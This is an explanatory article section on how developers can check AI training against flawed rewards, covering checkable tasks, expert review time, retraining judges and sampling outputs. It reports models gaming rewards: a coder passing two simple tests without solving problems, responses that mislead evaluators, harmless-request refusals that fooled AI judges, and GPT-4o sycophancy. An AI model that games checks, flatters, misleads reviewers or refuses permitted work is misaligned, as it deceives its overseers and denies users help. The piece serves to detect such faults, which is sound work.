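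### Tasks with answers that developers can check

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of human approval. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence for including tasks with checkable answers in training and evaluation.

But the check has to be thorough. The reward for programming also came from an automatic check, which used two tests per program, and the model learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem.

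Tasks that a program can check cover only some of what users ask for, because no program can verify that advice or an essay is good. These tasks can still expose general faults. For example, a model that refuses harmless requests will do badly on simple factual questions if it refuses those too. If a model has a large lead in preference comparisons but no improvement on related checkable tasks, that is a reason to look more closely at its responses.

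### Expert review

Expertise helps less when experts are short of time. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. The known answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or more skilled evaluators would have reduced the error rate, but developers can at least give reviewers fewer responses and enough time to check the claims in each.

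Experts also need the authority to stop a launch. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to the test results. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good, and to test for sycophancy before launching. These measures address what went wrong in April 2025, but the promise alone doesn't show that they work.

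### Judges retrained as models change

A trained judge becomes less reliable as the models it evaluates improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges by applying three methods to each of three models. Each training example was a difficult mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect response from older, weaker models. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on responses from newer, stronger models.

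Judges trained on the newer responses did up to 7.6 points better on them and at most 3.3 points worse on the older ones. Developers may not have to train a new judge from scratch each time, since further training of the old judge on newer responses worked about as well for two of the three judges.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training data, by up to 10.2 points. A judge that does well on familiar questions may therefore be less reliable on the new ones that developers need for a fair comparison.

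These results concern models that improved. The best evidence on models that had learned to exploit the judge comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who compared summarization models trained with and without new human verdicts on their latest responses. Labelers preferred the model trained with new verdicts 71% of the time, and the other model's summaries were often inaccurate. But new verdicts did not stop the models from copying whole sentences, and asking the same labelers again cannot correct a mistake they keep making.

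### Reading the responses

Developers can also read what the model writes, which is how the researchers discovered the refusals that had fooled two AI judges. Ziegler and colleagues published samples of their models' output so that readers would not have to rely on the labelers.

A small sample is usually enough to find a common fault. If 10% of responses contain the fault, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one example. For a fault in 1% of responses, the chance is only 18%. Developers can improve their chances by reading the responses that gained the most reward during training, or those on which two judges disagree.

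Reading a model's outputs works best for finding faults that are obvious once someone looks. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples can be misled like anyone else. They also tried to detect wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

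Sycophancy can be hard to see in a single response because a flattering answer can look like a friendly one. To find it, developers can give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's opinion and check whether its factual claims change.
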